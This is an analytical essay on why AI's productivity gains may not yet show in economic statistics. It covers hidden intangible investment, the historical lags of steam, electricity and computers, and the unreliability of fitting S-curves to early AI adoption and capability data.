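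For the statistics to miss a 3-point effect, firms would have to be spending seven or eight uncounted dollars for each counted one. There is some precedent for such ratios, as an earlier study cited by Brynjolfsson and colleagues valued a dollar of computer capital at up to $11.80, although with a standard error of about $4. But for AI today, that ratio would mean firms were spending more than 7 percent of national output on reorganising themselves around it. This is hard to believe when their executives use AI for an hour and a half a week and mostly report that it has changed nothing.

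Brynjolfsson and his co-authors made a similar calculation for 2017. American GDP was growing 0.55 percentage points a year more slowly than before the financial crisis, a shortfall of $107 billion. Companies were investing $26 billion to $39 billion in AI, so AI could explain the gap only if each dollar invested came with another $2.70 to $4.10 that went uncounted. They considered this plausible for 2017, but not for earlier years, when AI investment was much smaller. In a later abstract of the paper, they call the AI effects "small but growing".

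They found more evidence of a J-curve in older technology. After they added intangible investments linked to research, software and computer hardware, total factor productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. The gap widened by about 0.3 percentage points a year. An error of that size matters to economists studying a slowdown, but it would not hide an economic take-off.

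The size of the error also depends on the country. *The Productivity J-Curve from an International Perspective* (Bounfour, Edamura and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to listed companies in France, Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States from 2006 to 2020. It found that official figures understated American productivity growth by up to 1.6 percentage points at times, mostly because of software, but by much less elsewhere. The paper attributes this gap to European and Japanese firms buying software that American firms had paid to develop, and avoiding expensive reorganisation. Anyone who attributes Europe's missing AI gains to the J-curve therefore needs to show that European firms are now making investments they mostly did not make in that period.

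These estimates rely heavily on stock prices. If investors value a company at more than its recorded assets, the method counts much of the difference as intangible capital. This is reasonable if investors are right, but if they have overpaid for AI companies, the method would count a bubble as hidden investment, just when people most wanted to tell the two apart.

### Chips from abroad

Some of AI's effects appear in another country's statistics. TechSpot reported that Goldman Sachs analysts called AI's effect on the American economy in 2025 "basically zero". GDP grew by 2.2 percent that year, and the analyst Joseph Politano estimated that AI contributed about 0.2 points of that growth. The Richmond Fed, by contrast, attributed nearly 92 percent of GDP growth in the first half of 2025 to AI investment.

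Much of the disagreement comes from imports, which are subtracted in calculating GDP. Analysts cited by TechSpot estimate that about three-quarters of the big technology companies' planned capital spending could add to GDP in Taiwan and other Asian manufacturing centres. On that estimate, $100 spent on an American data centre would add about $25 to American GDP. Money and Banking finds that investment related to AI was adding about one percentage point to American growth by early 2026, close to the record set in 1999. But that figure is before subtracting imports, and it includes all investment in software, research and information-processing equipment.

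A data centre would add the same amount to GDP in the year it was built whether its computers went on to design medicines or stood idle. Goldman's figure of "basically zero" therefore doesn't show whether AI works, and it is about as uninformative as "nearly 92 percent" for forecasting how useful AI will be.

### Free answers, falling prices and spare time

GDP values things at the price people pay, so a free chatbot answer adds nothing to it directly. Someone who stops paying an adviser $200 and asks a free chatbot instead may get equally good advice, but GDP falls by $200. Brynjolfsson and other economists have proposed a supplementary measure, GDP-B, which would estimate how much consumers benefit from such free goods.

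Price indices can also hide gains in paid services. Statisticians often cannot count what a service firm produces, so they estimate it by adjusting the firm's revenue for price changes. A translation agency, for example, might have sold 10,000 pages a year at $100 each before AI and 20,000 pages at $50 with it. Its output has doubled but its revenue is still $1 million, so if the price index misses the price cut, the official figures show no growth. Soto and colleagues warn of this problem, and add that AI's contribution may be scattered across the industries that buy it. If a bank uses AI to process loans more cheaply, productivity rises in banking, and the accounts don't connect the gain with the software.

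Saved time may also become leisure. An employee who finishes a report an hour early and reads the news for the rest of the day is better off, but her employer records the same output and the same hours. If she goes home early and her recorded hours fall, measured productivity rises. Bick and colleagues ask only how much time people save, so we can't tell these cases apart from their figures.

There is little direct evidence on where the saved time goes. *Employees using AI are working faster, but the economy isn't more efficient* (Bove, 2026) describes a study of 200 employees at an American technology company who filled the time they saved with other tasks and took fewer breaks. Most ended up working longer. In the Danish study, 19 percent of workers at firms that provided chatbots and training said they saved more than an hour a day, yet recorded hours did not change noticeably. Workers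 leaving early is therefore unlikely to explain the missing gains, but slack during the working day and extra tasks of little value still could.

### Can mismeasurement hide a boom?

Economists have blamed disappointing productivity figures on mismeasurement before. After productivity growth slowed in the mid-2000s, some suggested that free digital services and faulty price indices were hiding the true gains. Chad Syverson, one of the three economists who proposed the J-curve, tested this idea in 2017 and, according to Brynjolfsson and colleagues, found that such mismeasurement was real but probably too small to explain the slowdown. They turned to hidden investment partly for that reason.

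A measurement error also has to grow over time to hide faster growth. If statisticians miss 5 percent of output every year, they understate the level of output but still get its growth rate right. Free AI services could hide an effect of 3 percentage points a year only if their uncounted value rose each year by 3 percent of GDP. In the American economy of roughly $30 trillion, that is about $900 billion, or more than $3,000 per adult, with another increase of the same size the following year. People get a lot of value from free chatbots, but probably not that much.

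In *Measuring AI's economic impact* (2025), the economist Diane Coyle argues that GDP is at best a lagging sign of structural change. She would also track energy consumption, the use of data and how people spend their time. Better indicators would help to distinguish slow AI progress from rapid progress. Economists in a survey described by Money and Banking expected unemployment in 2030 to be similar in either case, but expected the share of work done with AI to differ sharply. A calm labour market in the next few years would therefore be weak evidence about how fast AI is progressing.

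### Errors in AI's favour

Productivity statistics can also make AI's effect look larger than it is. *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, argues that the recent pickup in output per hour comes mainly from firms letting their workforces shrink after keeping more workers than they needed through 2020 and 2021. Annual growth in labour input was about 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013 to 2019, while output growth barely changed. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose to about 5 percent a year.

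CSIS tested the explanation by comparing industries. Those that had kept the most surplus labour later cut the growth of their hours the most. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, predicted where hours shrank or productivity accelerated. This counts against AI as the cause of the pickup, but the industry productivity figures end in 2024, before AI agents were in wide use. Slow growth in hours is also weak evidence for either side, because gaps between output growth and job growth are common. According to The Economist, they have reached at least two percentage points in nearly a third of years since 1950.

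An investment boom can also raise labour productivity without raising total factor productivity, because extra equipment increases output per hour. RAND, a research institute, cautions that a temporary surge in investment can therefore give a misleading picture of the long-term trend. The San Francisco Fed's two probabilities, 57 percent for labour productivity and 21 percent for total factor productivity, are consistent with this effect.

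In Brynjolfsson's J-curve model, official figures overstate growth once firms begin to benefit from their earlier investments. He declared in February 2026 that the United States was entering this "harvest phase". Optimists who adjust the figures upward for hidden gains during the investment phase should therefore be ready to adjust them downward during the harvest phase.

Revisions can be reversed. In June 2026 the Bureau of Labor Statistics cut its estimate of annualised productivity growth in the first quarter from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, as Quartz (2026) reported. By September the Bureau had raised it back to 0.8 percent.

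## How long did steam, electricity and computers take to show up?

Steam made its largest contribution to British productivity growth 80 to 100 years after James Watt patented his engine. Electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, and the personal computer took about 15 to raise national productivity growth. Economists who think AI's gains are merely late usually cite these three technologies. All three are famous because they succeeded, so we can use them to estimate how long a success may take, but not how likely it is.

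### Steam

Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how many percentage points a year steam then added to British labour productivity growth.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | none yet | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | none yet | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
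| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.21 |

His method, growth accounting, adds two parts. The first is the growth of steam power per worker, multiplied by steam engines' share of national income. The second is the saving from steam power becoming cheaper to supply. Steam power per worker grew by 3.9 percent a year in both 1800–1830 and 1870–1910. But steam engines' share of national income was only 0.4 percent in the earlier period, so this growth added less than 0.02 percentage points a year. In the later period the share was 2.2 percent, and the same growth added 0.09 points.

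Steam's share stayed small for so long because Watt's engine was expensive to run. It worked at low pressure and burned 12.5 pounds of coal for work that a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century could do with 5. High-pressure engines needed better boilers, which were not worth the money for textile mills until the 1840s. A horsepower of steam cost a typical Lancashire mill about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830, and in 1830 Britain still got no more power from steam than from water. By 1870 the cost had fallen to £8. Much of the 80-year lag was therefore the time engineers took to improve the engine, and until then mill owners had good reason to keep their water wheels.

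Most of steam's peak contribution came from railways, and the first major line, from Liverpool to Manchester, opened 61 years after Watt's patent. Someone measuring steam's effect in 1800 could have looked at pumps and mills but not at railways, its most valuable use.

Even at its peak, steam added only 0.38 percentage points a year to productivity growth. An effect would need to be more than four times as large to stand out from the ordinary swings in today's American productivity figures. Crafts leaves out benefits that spilled over to other industries, such as the growth of larger industrial centres, but he thinks these also came mostly after 1850.

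### Electricity

The economic historian Paul David made electricity the standard comparison for computers in his 1990 paper *The Dynamo and the Computer*, and restated the argument in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Thomas Edison introduced central generating stations in 1881, but at the end of that decade electric motors still made up less than 0.5 percent of mechanical power capacity in American factories. Their share reached about 5 percent in 1899 and 11 percent in 1904. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) puts it at 25 percent in 1909.

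Electricity supplied just over 50 percent of factory power in 1919 and nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (2003). They also find that total factor productivity in manufacturing grew by less than 1 percent a year for some three decades before 1919, and then by more than 5 percent a year from 1919 to 1929. The large gains therefore came after half of factory power was already electric.

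The early gains were small because many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor but kept the old shafts and belts. In a steam-powered factory, as Devine describes it, one engine turned long metal shafts that hung from the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. The shafts turned all day even if only a few machines were working, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows beneath the shafts, even if that didn't suit the order of the work.

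Factories later divided their machines into groups, each driven by its own motor through a short shaft. This "group drive" typically cut coal use by 20 to 25 percent. But fuel for power made up only 0.5 to 3 percent of production costs, so the saving was at most 0.75 percent of those costs.

The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor and did away with the shafts. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter, single-storey factories. In 1901 the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20 or 30 percent with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Engineers had good evidence of large gains in individual factories nearly twenty years before such gains appeared in manufacturing as a whole.

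Most owners waited because their old factories still worked, and replacing them would not have paid. Electricity also stayed expensive. According to David, its real price fell by only 1.3 percent a year from 1892 to 1902, but by 10 percent a year from 1912 to 1920, as power companies built larger stations and connected their networks. The 1920s were then a good time to invest in new plants.

Electricity wasn't the only cause of the boom. Mass immigration from Europe had ended, and real industrial wages after 1920 were 50 to 70 percent higher than ten years before. David and Wright think this pushed employers to choose workers more carefully and keep them longer. They find that productivity growth sped up in 13 of 14 groups of manufacturing industries, which suggests a common cause. But electric power and expensive labour both affected nearly every industry, so this finding can't separate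 their effects.

### Computers

Robert Solow wrote in a July 1987 book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Seven years later, two Federal Reserve economists, Oliner and Sichel (1994), asked how big this puzzle was in *Computers and Output Growth Revisited*. They later summarised their answer as no puzzle, "just unrealistic expectations".

They used the same kind of growth accounting that Crafts later applied to steam:

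contribution of computers to growth = (share of income that computers earn) × (growth of the computer stock)

In the first half of the 1990s, computer hardware earned about 1.4 percent of business income, and the stock of hardware grew by about 17 percent a year. Multiplying the two gives hardware's contribution to output growth, 0.24 percentage points a year. Even if firms earned a normal return on every machine, computers were too small a part of the economy to add much more.

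Soon afterwards, growth in output per hour accelerated. It had averaged about 1.6 percent a year in the early 1990s, but in the late 1990s it was close to 2.7 percent. Oliner and Sichel (2000), in *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, attribute about two-thirds of the acceleration to information technology. Nearly half a percentage point came from firms using more computers, software and communication equipment, and another quarter of a point from more efficient production of computers and the chips inside them.

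The 1994 arithmetic was right about the past, but Oliner and Sichel could not have used it to predict the next few years because it takes the growth of the computer stock as given. Business investment in computers more than quadrupled after 1995, as prices fell faster and networks made each machine more useful. Computers' share of income rose only a little, to 1.65 percent in 1996–98. Their contribution to annual growth rose to about 0.6 points, so the stock must have been growing by about 36 percent a year, twice as fast as before.

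The computer industry's growth would have been a better guide to its later effect than its size. A Kansas City Fed article, *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy* (1998), mentions analysts who thought computers could not have a large effect because their share of GDP was small. Yet the computer sector had grown by over 26 percent a year from 1982 to 1996, and by more than 55 percent in the last part of that period. Similarly, estimates that multiply the share of work done with AI by the time it saves can show that AI's effect is small now, but both numbers may change quickly.

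Computers were also contributing more in 1987 than Solow's remark suggests. Using Oliner and Sichel's later figures, Crafts calculates that information and communications technology added 0.68 points a year to American productivity growth from 1974 to 1990. That was half of that growth, and more than steam added to British growth at its peak. The American figures adjust for the improving quality of computers, which Crafts thinks may inflate the number by about 0.2 points, but it would still be above steam's. Computers seemed to be doing nothing partly because growth from other sources was weak. In an earlier comparison, *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, Crafts suggests that the real paradox is why economists expected more from computers sooner.

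Even during the boom, Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, doubted that computers were helping the businesses that used them. As Oliner and Sichel recount, Gordon argued in 1999 that better production of computers explained all of the acceleration in trend productivity, once he had adjusted for the business cycle and for changes in how statisticians measured prices. Both sides put the contribution of computer manufacturing at about 0.3 percentage points, but they disagreed about any gains beyond that.

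The boom was also short. Output per hour grew by roughly 3 percent a year in the late 1990s and early 2000s, as Frey recalls in Social Europe, but growth averaged only 1.5 percent from 2007 to 2019. Computers did matter, as some people had expected, but anyone who expected the growth rate of the late 1990s to last was wrong within about ten years.

### Why the gains came late

Expensive coal delayed steam, expensive power delayed electric motors, and expensive parts delayed computers. Semiconductors and telecommunications equipment stayed expensive throughout the 1980s, according to a July 2026 study of the computer era by Elsie Peng, an economist at Goldman Sachs, which Lichtenberg (2026) describes in *Goldman economist offers a reality check on AI adoption*. Prices fell in the 1990s after regulators intervened and competition increased.

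Computers also became more valuable as more people connected them. Email is useful only if other people have it, and most internet applications were worth little until the internet had many users. The number of users mattered for electricity too, because power became cheap only when large stations could serve many customers over a wide area.

But Peng thinks the biggest obstacle was reorganisation. She estimates that each dollar of computer and communications hardware needed at least $1.70 of other investment, in software, data systems and new ways of working. Firms did not spend heavily on reorganisation until the mid-1990s, more than ten years after they began buying personal computers. The industries that eventually gained most had invested the most in redesigning their work, and were not the earliest adopters or the biggest buyers of hardware.

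In the meantime, David writes, many companies used personal computers as terminals for the mainframes they already owned, much as factory owners had attached electric motors to their old shafts. New software let employees make better-looking reports and presentations, but it did little to change how departments worked together. Some of these changes improved customer service without raising measured output.

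Not all of these obstacles apply to AI. A firm can use a language model over the internet on computers it already owns, so it doesn't have to wait for new wiring or a new building. A chatbot is also useful to an employee whose colleagues don't have one, so network effects should delay AI less than they delayed email. But firms still have to reorganise, and according to Peng's evidence, that caused most of the delay last time.

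### Does the lag carry over to AI?

Countries have been adopting new technologies sooner after their invention. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 47 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies. A World Intellectual Property Organization working paper, *How do new technologies diffuse*, applied their approach to 31 technologies in 139 countries. It found an average lag of 41 years and also found that lags had shortened.

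These averages include many poor countries, so they are a bad guide to how soon American firms will adopt a technology. They also measure when a technology arrives, and its effect on productivity can come much later. Three years after ChatGPT's release, about two in five American workers used generative AI at work, which is very fast by historical standards, but it assisted only about 6 percent of working hours. American factories got about the same share of their power from electric motors around 1900, and the productivity boom came twenty years later. Working hours and horsepower are different measures, and AI use may grow much faster, but a large number of users doesn't mean that large productivity gains are close.

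Robin Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, expects AI to take decades to noticeably affect GDP growth or the share of people who work. He makes this forecast in Overcoming Bias' *AI Is GPT, & GPTs Go Slow*, where "GPT" stands for general-purpose technology. Steam, electricity and personal computers took decades to have wide effects, he argues, because firms had to reorganise and buy other things to go with them. Economists who said the same about the internet during the dot-com boom turned out to be basically right.

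Hanson quotes Andrew McAfee, who disagrees with him and expects generative AI's effects to come faster because it spreads over the internet and people can use it in ordinary language. Hanson replies that adding economic value takes much more than that, and that many firms have found it hard. The history supports him here, since buying a motor or a computer was never the difficult part. He is less convincing when he says he doesn't need to follow the technical details to see the big picture. Those details mattered a great deal for steam, which had little effect on growth until engineers made high pressure practical. How long AI takes will likewise depend partly on what the models become able to do, including how much of the reorganising they can do themselves.

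Comparing industries, Peng found that computers slightly reduced productivity growth for the first four years. The gains became statistically significant only after eight years and peaked at about 0.6 percentage points in year 12. Lichtenberg writes that if ChatGPT's launch in 2022 corresponds to the personal computer's in 1981, AI's productivity gains should begin around 2030 at the earliest and peak around 2034.

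That mapping is inexact. Peng's industry estimates point to 1993, twelve years after 1981, but national productivity growth did not accelerate until the second half of the 1990s. If AI takes 15 years to appear in the national figures, as the personal computer did, it will appear in 2037.

The pace of investment could bring the date forward or push it back. Peng finds that spending on AI hardware is rising faster than computer spending did at the same stage, while spending on reorganisation seems to be rising more slowly than in the 1990s. An Atlanta Fed survey implies that firms will spend about $280 billion in 2026 on the intangible investments that go with AI. That is less than the roughly $300 billion of capital spending the major AI firms committed to in 2025, and far below $1.70 for each dollar of hardware.

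Any such forecast also depends on when the clock starts. The table applies each lag to AI, counting from 2022.

| Technology and starting point | Years until the large gains | Same lag counted from 2022 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, from Watt's patent in 1769 | About 80 | About 2100 | Crafts |
| Electricity, from central stations in 1881 | About 40 | Early 2060s | David; Crafts |
| Computers, from the microprocessor in 1971 | About 25 | Late 2040s | David; Oliner and Sichel |
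| Computers, from the personal computer in 1981 | About 15 | About 2037 | Lichtenberg |

The starting date for AI is just as uncertain. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors were already explaining the missing gains from machine learning in 2017. If we count from that year, Peng's eight years ended in 2025 and her peak would come in 2029.

The decline in lags from 80 to 40 to 15 years may be a real trend, since it agrees with Comin and Hobijn's finding. But three cases with adjustable starting dates are a poor basis for concluding that AI will need only seven or eight years. Stephen Messer's forecast of five to eight years is similar to that estimate.

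David warned against treating his comparison as a timetable. Some critics thought computers were spreading too fast for electricity to be relevant, so he compared how fast the two had spread. From 1899 to 1914, the power of electric motors driving factory machinery grew by 26.2 percent a year relative to all mechanical power. From 1979 to 1997, computers' share of the services that businesses got from their equipment grew by 26.4 percent a year. He thought the close match was probably a coincidence. He wrote that the comparison showed it had been too early in 1990 to give up on computers, but could not show that a boom had to come, because that depended on decisions that firms and governments had yet to make.

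The histories also show how large the effects were, which people who cite them to explain AI's delay often leave out. Steam added 0.38 percentage points a year to growth at its peak. Information technology added about 1.8 points a year from 1996 to 2001, including both its use and its production. In the 1920s, total factor productivity in the American private economy grew by about 2 percent a year from all causes, electricity included. None of these technologies came close to lifting economic growth to the 5 to 10 percent a year that Amodei thinks possible. Someone who expects such growth from AI can cite these histories to explain why it hasn't happened yet, but needs a different argument to show that it will.

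## What can the early part of an adoption curve tell us about its end?

Early adoption figures show how fast a technology is spreading but contain almost no information about how far it will spread. We would expect a low share of users today whether the technology was going to stop at a tenth of the economy or reach all of it.

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with steam and electricity can instead fit an S-curve to data on AI adoption. The curve gives a ceiling and a date for the midpoint, but both are usually much less reliable than they look.

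### Two ceilings with the same beginning

The standard formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

f(t) = L / (1 + exp(−k(t − t0)))

Here f(t) is the share of people or firms using the technology at time t, in years, and L is the ceiling on that share. The growth rate k sets how steeply the curve climbs. The midpoint t0 is when adoption reaches half of L and stops speeding up.

Long before the midpoint, the exponential term in the denominator is much larger than 1, so leaving out the 1 hardly changes the result:

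f(t) ≈ L × exp(−k × t0) × exp(k × t)

The early part of a logistic adoption curve is approximately exponential, with growth rate k. The ceiling L and the midpoint t0 affect it only through the product L × exp(−k × t0), so early data can determine that product but not L and t0 separately. For example, a curve with a ceiling ten times higher and a midpoint ln(10)/k years later would look nearly the same early on.

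Suppose k is 0.7, so that use roughly doubles every year at first, and 1 percent of firms use the technology today. Raising the ceiling tenfold then delays the midpoint by only about 3.3 years. The table shows two such curves, with ceilings of 10 percent and 100 percent.

| Years from today | Share if the ceiling is 10% | Share if the ceiling is 100% |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.13% | 0.12% |
| −1 | 0.52% | 0.50% |
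| 0 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.1% | 3.9% |
| 3 | 4.8% | 7.6% |
| 6 | 8.8% | 40% |
| 10 | 9.9% | 92% |

In a survey of 5,000 firms, the difference between 0.52 and 0.50 percent a year ago is 26 users instead of 25, and the sampling error is about five. A slightly different growth rate would remove even that difference, since with k at 0.75 the lower ceiling also gives 0.50 percent for last year. Such data can't show which ceiling is right, even though the higher one gives more than four times the share after six years.

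Next year's survey would not settle the matter either, since the expected counts are 91 and 100 firms. The year after, they are 155 and 197, a gap of about three sampling errors. So in this example we would have to know the growth rate already, keep the survey questions the same, and wait two years.

### Fitted ceilings follow the data

Marketing researchers often forecast sales of new products with a related curve, which Frank Bass published in 1969. In the Bass model,

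new adopters per year = (p + q × N/m) × (m − N)

where N is the number of people who have adopted so far and m is the number who eventually will, so m is the ceiling. The coefficient of innovation, p, covers people who adopt without any prompting, and the coefficient of imitation, q, covers those who copy earlier adopters. If p is zero, this is the logistic curve again, with q as the growth rate.

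Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, examined what happens when researchers estimate the ceiling, m, from sales so far. The estimate was often close to the number of people who had adopted by the last period in the data, and it rose as later data came in. Across twelve innovations, when observed adoption was 10 percent higher, the estimated ceiling was roughly 5 percent higher and q was 10 percent lower. At that rate, a doubling of adoption would raise the estimated ceiling by about 40 percent.

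That drift could reflect real growth, because markets expand as populations rise and prices fall. To check, Van den Bulte and Lilien also simulated adoption with the Bass model itself, so they knew the true ceiling and knew that the model was correct. They fitted the model to these noisy artificial data by nonlinear least squares, which looks for the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors, and then added later observations. The estimates drifted about as much as they had for the real products.

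In conditions like those of marketing studies, the estimated ceiling could be 20 percent too low and q 30 percent too high. The bias depended on the noise, the number of observations and how far adoption still was from its true ceiling. It arises because the data contain too little variety for a model this complex, so quite different combinations of p, q and m fit about equally well. Statisticians call this problem ill-conditioning. In a test on six innovations, making the model more flexible by adding parameters made the drift larger.

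The 20 percent underestimate of the ceiling is small next to the tenfold difference in the table, but it is a bias, the error that remains after averaging over many fits. A single estimate can miss by more.

Forecasters also can't correct for this drift by adding 20 percent. Bemmaor and Lee (2002), in *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*, found that its direction depends on who adopts when. If a product has a longer tail of late adopters than the Bass model allows for, the estimates move the opposite way as data accumulate.

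### Why the slowdown is hard to see coming

Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, explain the problem by separating growth from the force that slows it. The logistic curve is the solution of this equation:

growth per year = k × f × (1 − f/L)

The last factor, the damping term, starts near 1 and falls to zero as adoption approaches the ceiling. When 1 percent of firms use a technology, the damping term is 0.90 if the ceiling is 10 percent and 0.99 if it is 100 percent. To find the ceiling, a forecaster has to detect this small difference while estimating k from the same noisy figures. Past the midpoint, the data become informative about the ceiling but not about the initial growth rate.

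Real technologies may also slow down in a way that a logistic curve doesn't describe. Sandberg and colleagues describe a family of S-curves with no damping until adoption reaches half the ceiling. Below that point, curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect measurements could not distinguish them. Fitting a logistic curve to such data would still produce a ceiling, but the number would come from the choice of formula.

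Early adoption can be a poor guide to later adoption when early users differ from later ones. Software firms may have taken up AI quickly because it suits their work. If so, we can infer little from them about adoption by hospitals or builders. In one pair of simulated epidemics, Sandberg and colleagues divided the population into groups of 10 and 90 percent with different immunity and incubation periods. The two epidemics had the same case numbers for 18 days and then diverged sharply.

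Forecasters who fit S-curves to early data therefore tend to conclude that the midpoint is close to the present and that the ceiling is about twice the current level. In another simulated epidemic, the later the forecast was made, the later the estimated midpoint was, until the real midpoint arrived. The same thing happened with COVID-19. A paper published in July 2020 predicted a peak in late October and a worldwide total of 14.12 million infections. By September 2021 the count was at least ten times that.

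### An S-curve for AI's abilities

In early 2026, researchers made a similar forecast about AI models' ability rather than their adoption, but the mathematics of fitting a curve is the same. They used a measure from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, called the 50 percent time horizon. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of software task at which a model should succeed half the time, where length means the time a human expert needs. In 2025 METR reported that this horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

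In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) disputed that the growth was exponential. They fitted a logistic curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025. The curve's midpoint was 6 June 2025, eight months before they published. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint value. Models released around that date had horizons of one and a half to two hours, so the curve implied that progress would level off at three to four hours.

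At least one model had already passed that level. On 19 December 2025 METR had added Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, but it was not among the 15 models in the fit. Two weeks after the paper came out, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, at about 12 hours. In May 2026 it added an early version of Claude Mythos, at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

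METR had switched to a larger set of tasks by then, which raised the figures for some older models by about half. That increase is far too small to reconcile a ceiling of three to four hours with a measurement of 12 hours. Progress was uneven, though, and several other models from early 2026 scored only about six hours.

The S-curve had matched the past very well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for the exponential curve. But Ge and colleagues concede that this comparison is unfair, because they chose their curve to minimise errors in the horizon itself, which gives most of the weight to the latest models, while METR minimised errors in the horizon's logarithm. They also had no later data to test their curve on. They aimed to show that forecasts of exponential growth are fragile, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own, and they called continued exponential improvement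 plausible.

A second model in their paper has held up better. It multiplies two S-curves, one for a model's basic abilities and one for reasoning, which means working through a problem in steps. The estimated midpoints are November 2024 for basic abilities and June 2026 for reasoning. On this account, reasoning took over as the source of growth as basic abilities levelled off, and progress will stall unless another breakthrough as large as reasoning follows.

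This model's forecast stays close to the exponential one until about July 2026. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that the series of measurements ended with Claude Mythos in May. These measurements therefore can't show which forecast was right.

Nguyen and Fithian accept that the measured growth was exponential but question what a given increase in the horizon means. By their estimate, going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A curve that bends when plotted in hours could therefore be straight on a scale of difficulty, or the other way round. Adoption is easier to forecast in this respect, because the share of firms that use a technology has a fixed meaning and cannot exceed 100 percent.

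### No licence to assume a high ceiling

Early data can't establish a high ceiling any more than a low one. Fast growth doesn't help, because a technology can spread quickly through a small market. In the table above, adoption doubled every year both on the way to 10 percent and on the way to 100 percent.

The reanalysis *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* makes this point for AI's abilities. It fits steady exponential growth, two curves that allow faster growth, and a logistic curve, which has a ceiling, to the time horizons of models up to GPT-5.2. All four fit about equally well. With steady exponential growth, models reach tasks that take a person a month in September 2028, on average. They do so in November 2027 with the quadratic curve, which accelerates, and almost never with the logistic curve. METR rejects the logistic curve because it has seen no slowdown,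 but adds that small differences in early data can produce "wildly different asymptotes", meaning ceilings. That is a good reason to distrust any particular ceiling, but it doesn't show that the ceiling is far away.

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander grants that every exponential eventually levels off, but objects to assuming that this will happen now, as forecasters of solar power did year after year. If we know nothing about the process behind a trend, he suggests estimating how long it will last with Lindy's Law, which says that a trend will on average last about as long again as it has lasted so far. Under a common version of this rule, the chance that a trend that has lasted T years will end within the next x years is x/(T + x). Alexander dates AI's current trend from 2019, seven years before he wrote. The formula then gives a 2 in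 9 chance, or 22 percent, that the trend ends within two years.

A forecast from Lindy's Law depends heavily on when the trend is said to have started. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, the first of which came out in September 2024. If we date the current trend from then, it was less than two years old when Alexander wrote, and the rule gives slightly better than even odds of another change within two years, either a slowdown or a further acceleration. Lindy's Law is a reasonable check on someone who is certain that progress is about to stop, but it is too sensitive to the starting date to support a confident forecast of seven more years.

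### What does help

Information other than the curve itself can narrow the range of possible ceilings. Epidemiologists can estimate how many people a disease will infect from the number each patient infects. In the simplest model, if that number is three, the epidemic stops growing when two-thirds of the population have had the disease. Alexander gives the example of the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 kilometres an hour. He thinks a good engineer could have worked out the limit of the last type of engine, and a good economist could have predicted that no country would pay for the next type.

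Forecasters can know that a limit exists without knowing where it is. Oil is finite, and in 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert used this fact to predict that world production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Sandberg and colleagues note that production kept rising and that forecasters kept announcing an imminent peak. To locate the limit, forecasters would have needed to know how much oil producers could eventually extract at a price people would pay.

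Knowing the growth rate from another source also helps somewhat. Sandberg and colleagues repeatedly took five noisy points from the first half of a logistic curve whose ceiling was 1. Their estimates of the ceiling averaged 0.88 when they also had to estimate the growth rate and 1.04 when they knew it, but the standard deviation rose from 0.14 to 0.19. Knowing the growth rate therefore removed most of the bias but didn't make individual forecasts much more accurate.

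The surest remedy is to wait for data from beyond the midpoint. A simulation in *Trying to fit a logistic curve* shows how long the wait can be. The true curve again had a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and its midpoint at time 0. The fitting software found no answer with 16 noisy points from well before the midpoint, and it failed again with points right up to the midpoint. With data up to time 2, when the true curve had reached 88 percent of its ceiling, the software produced ceilings between 0.83 and 1.70. The range narrowed to between 0.90 and 1.18 only with data up to time 3, when the curve had reached 95 percent of its ceiling.

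This test was harsh because the noise was as large as many of the early values. Better measurement would improve the estimate of the growth rate much more than the estimate of the ceiling. A similar fit with 10,000 early points could estimate the growth rate to within about 10 percent, but still could not determine the ceiling or the midpoint.

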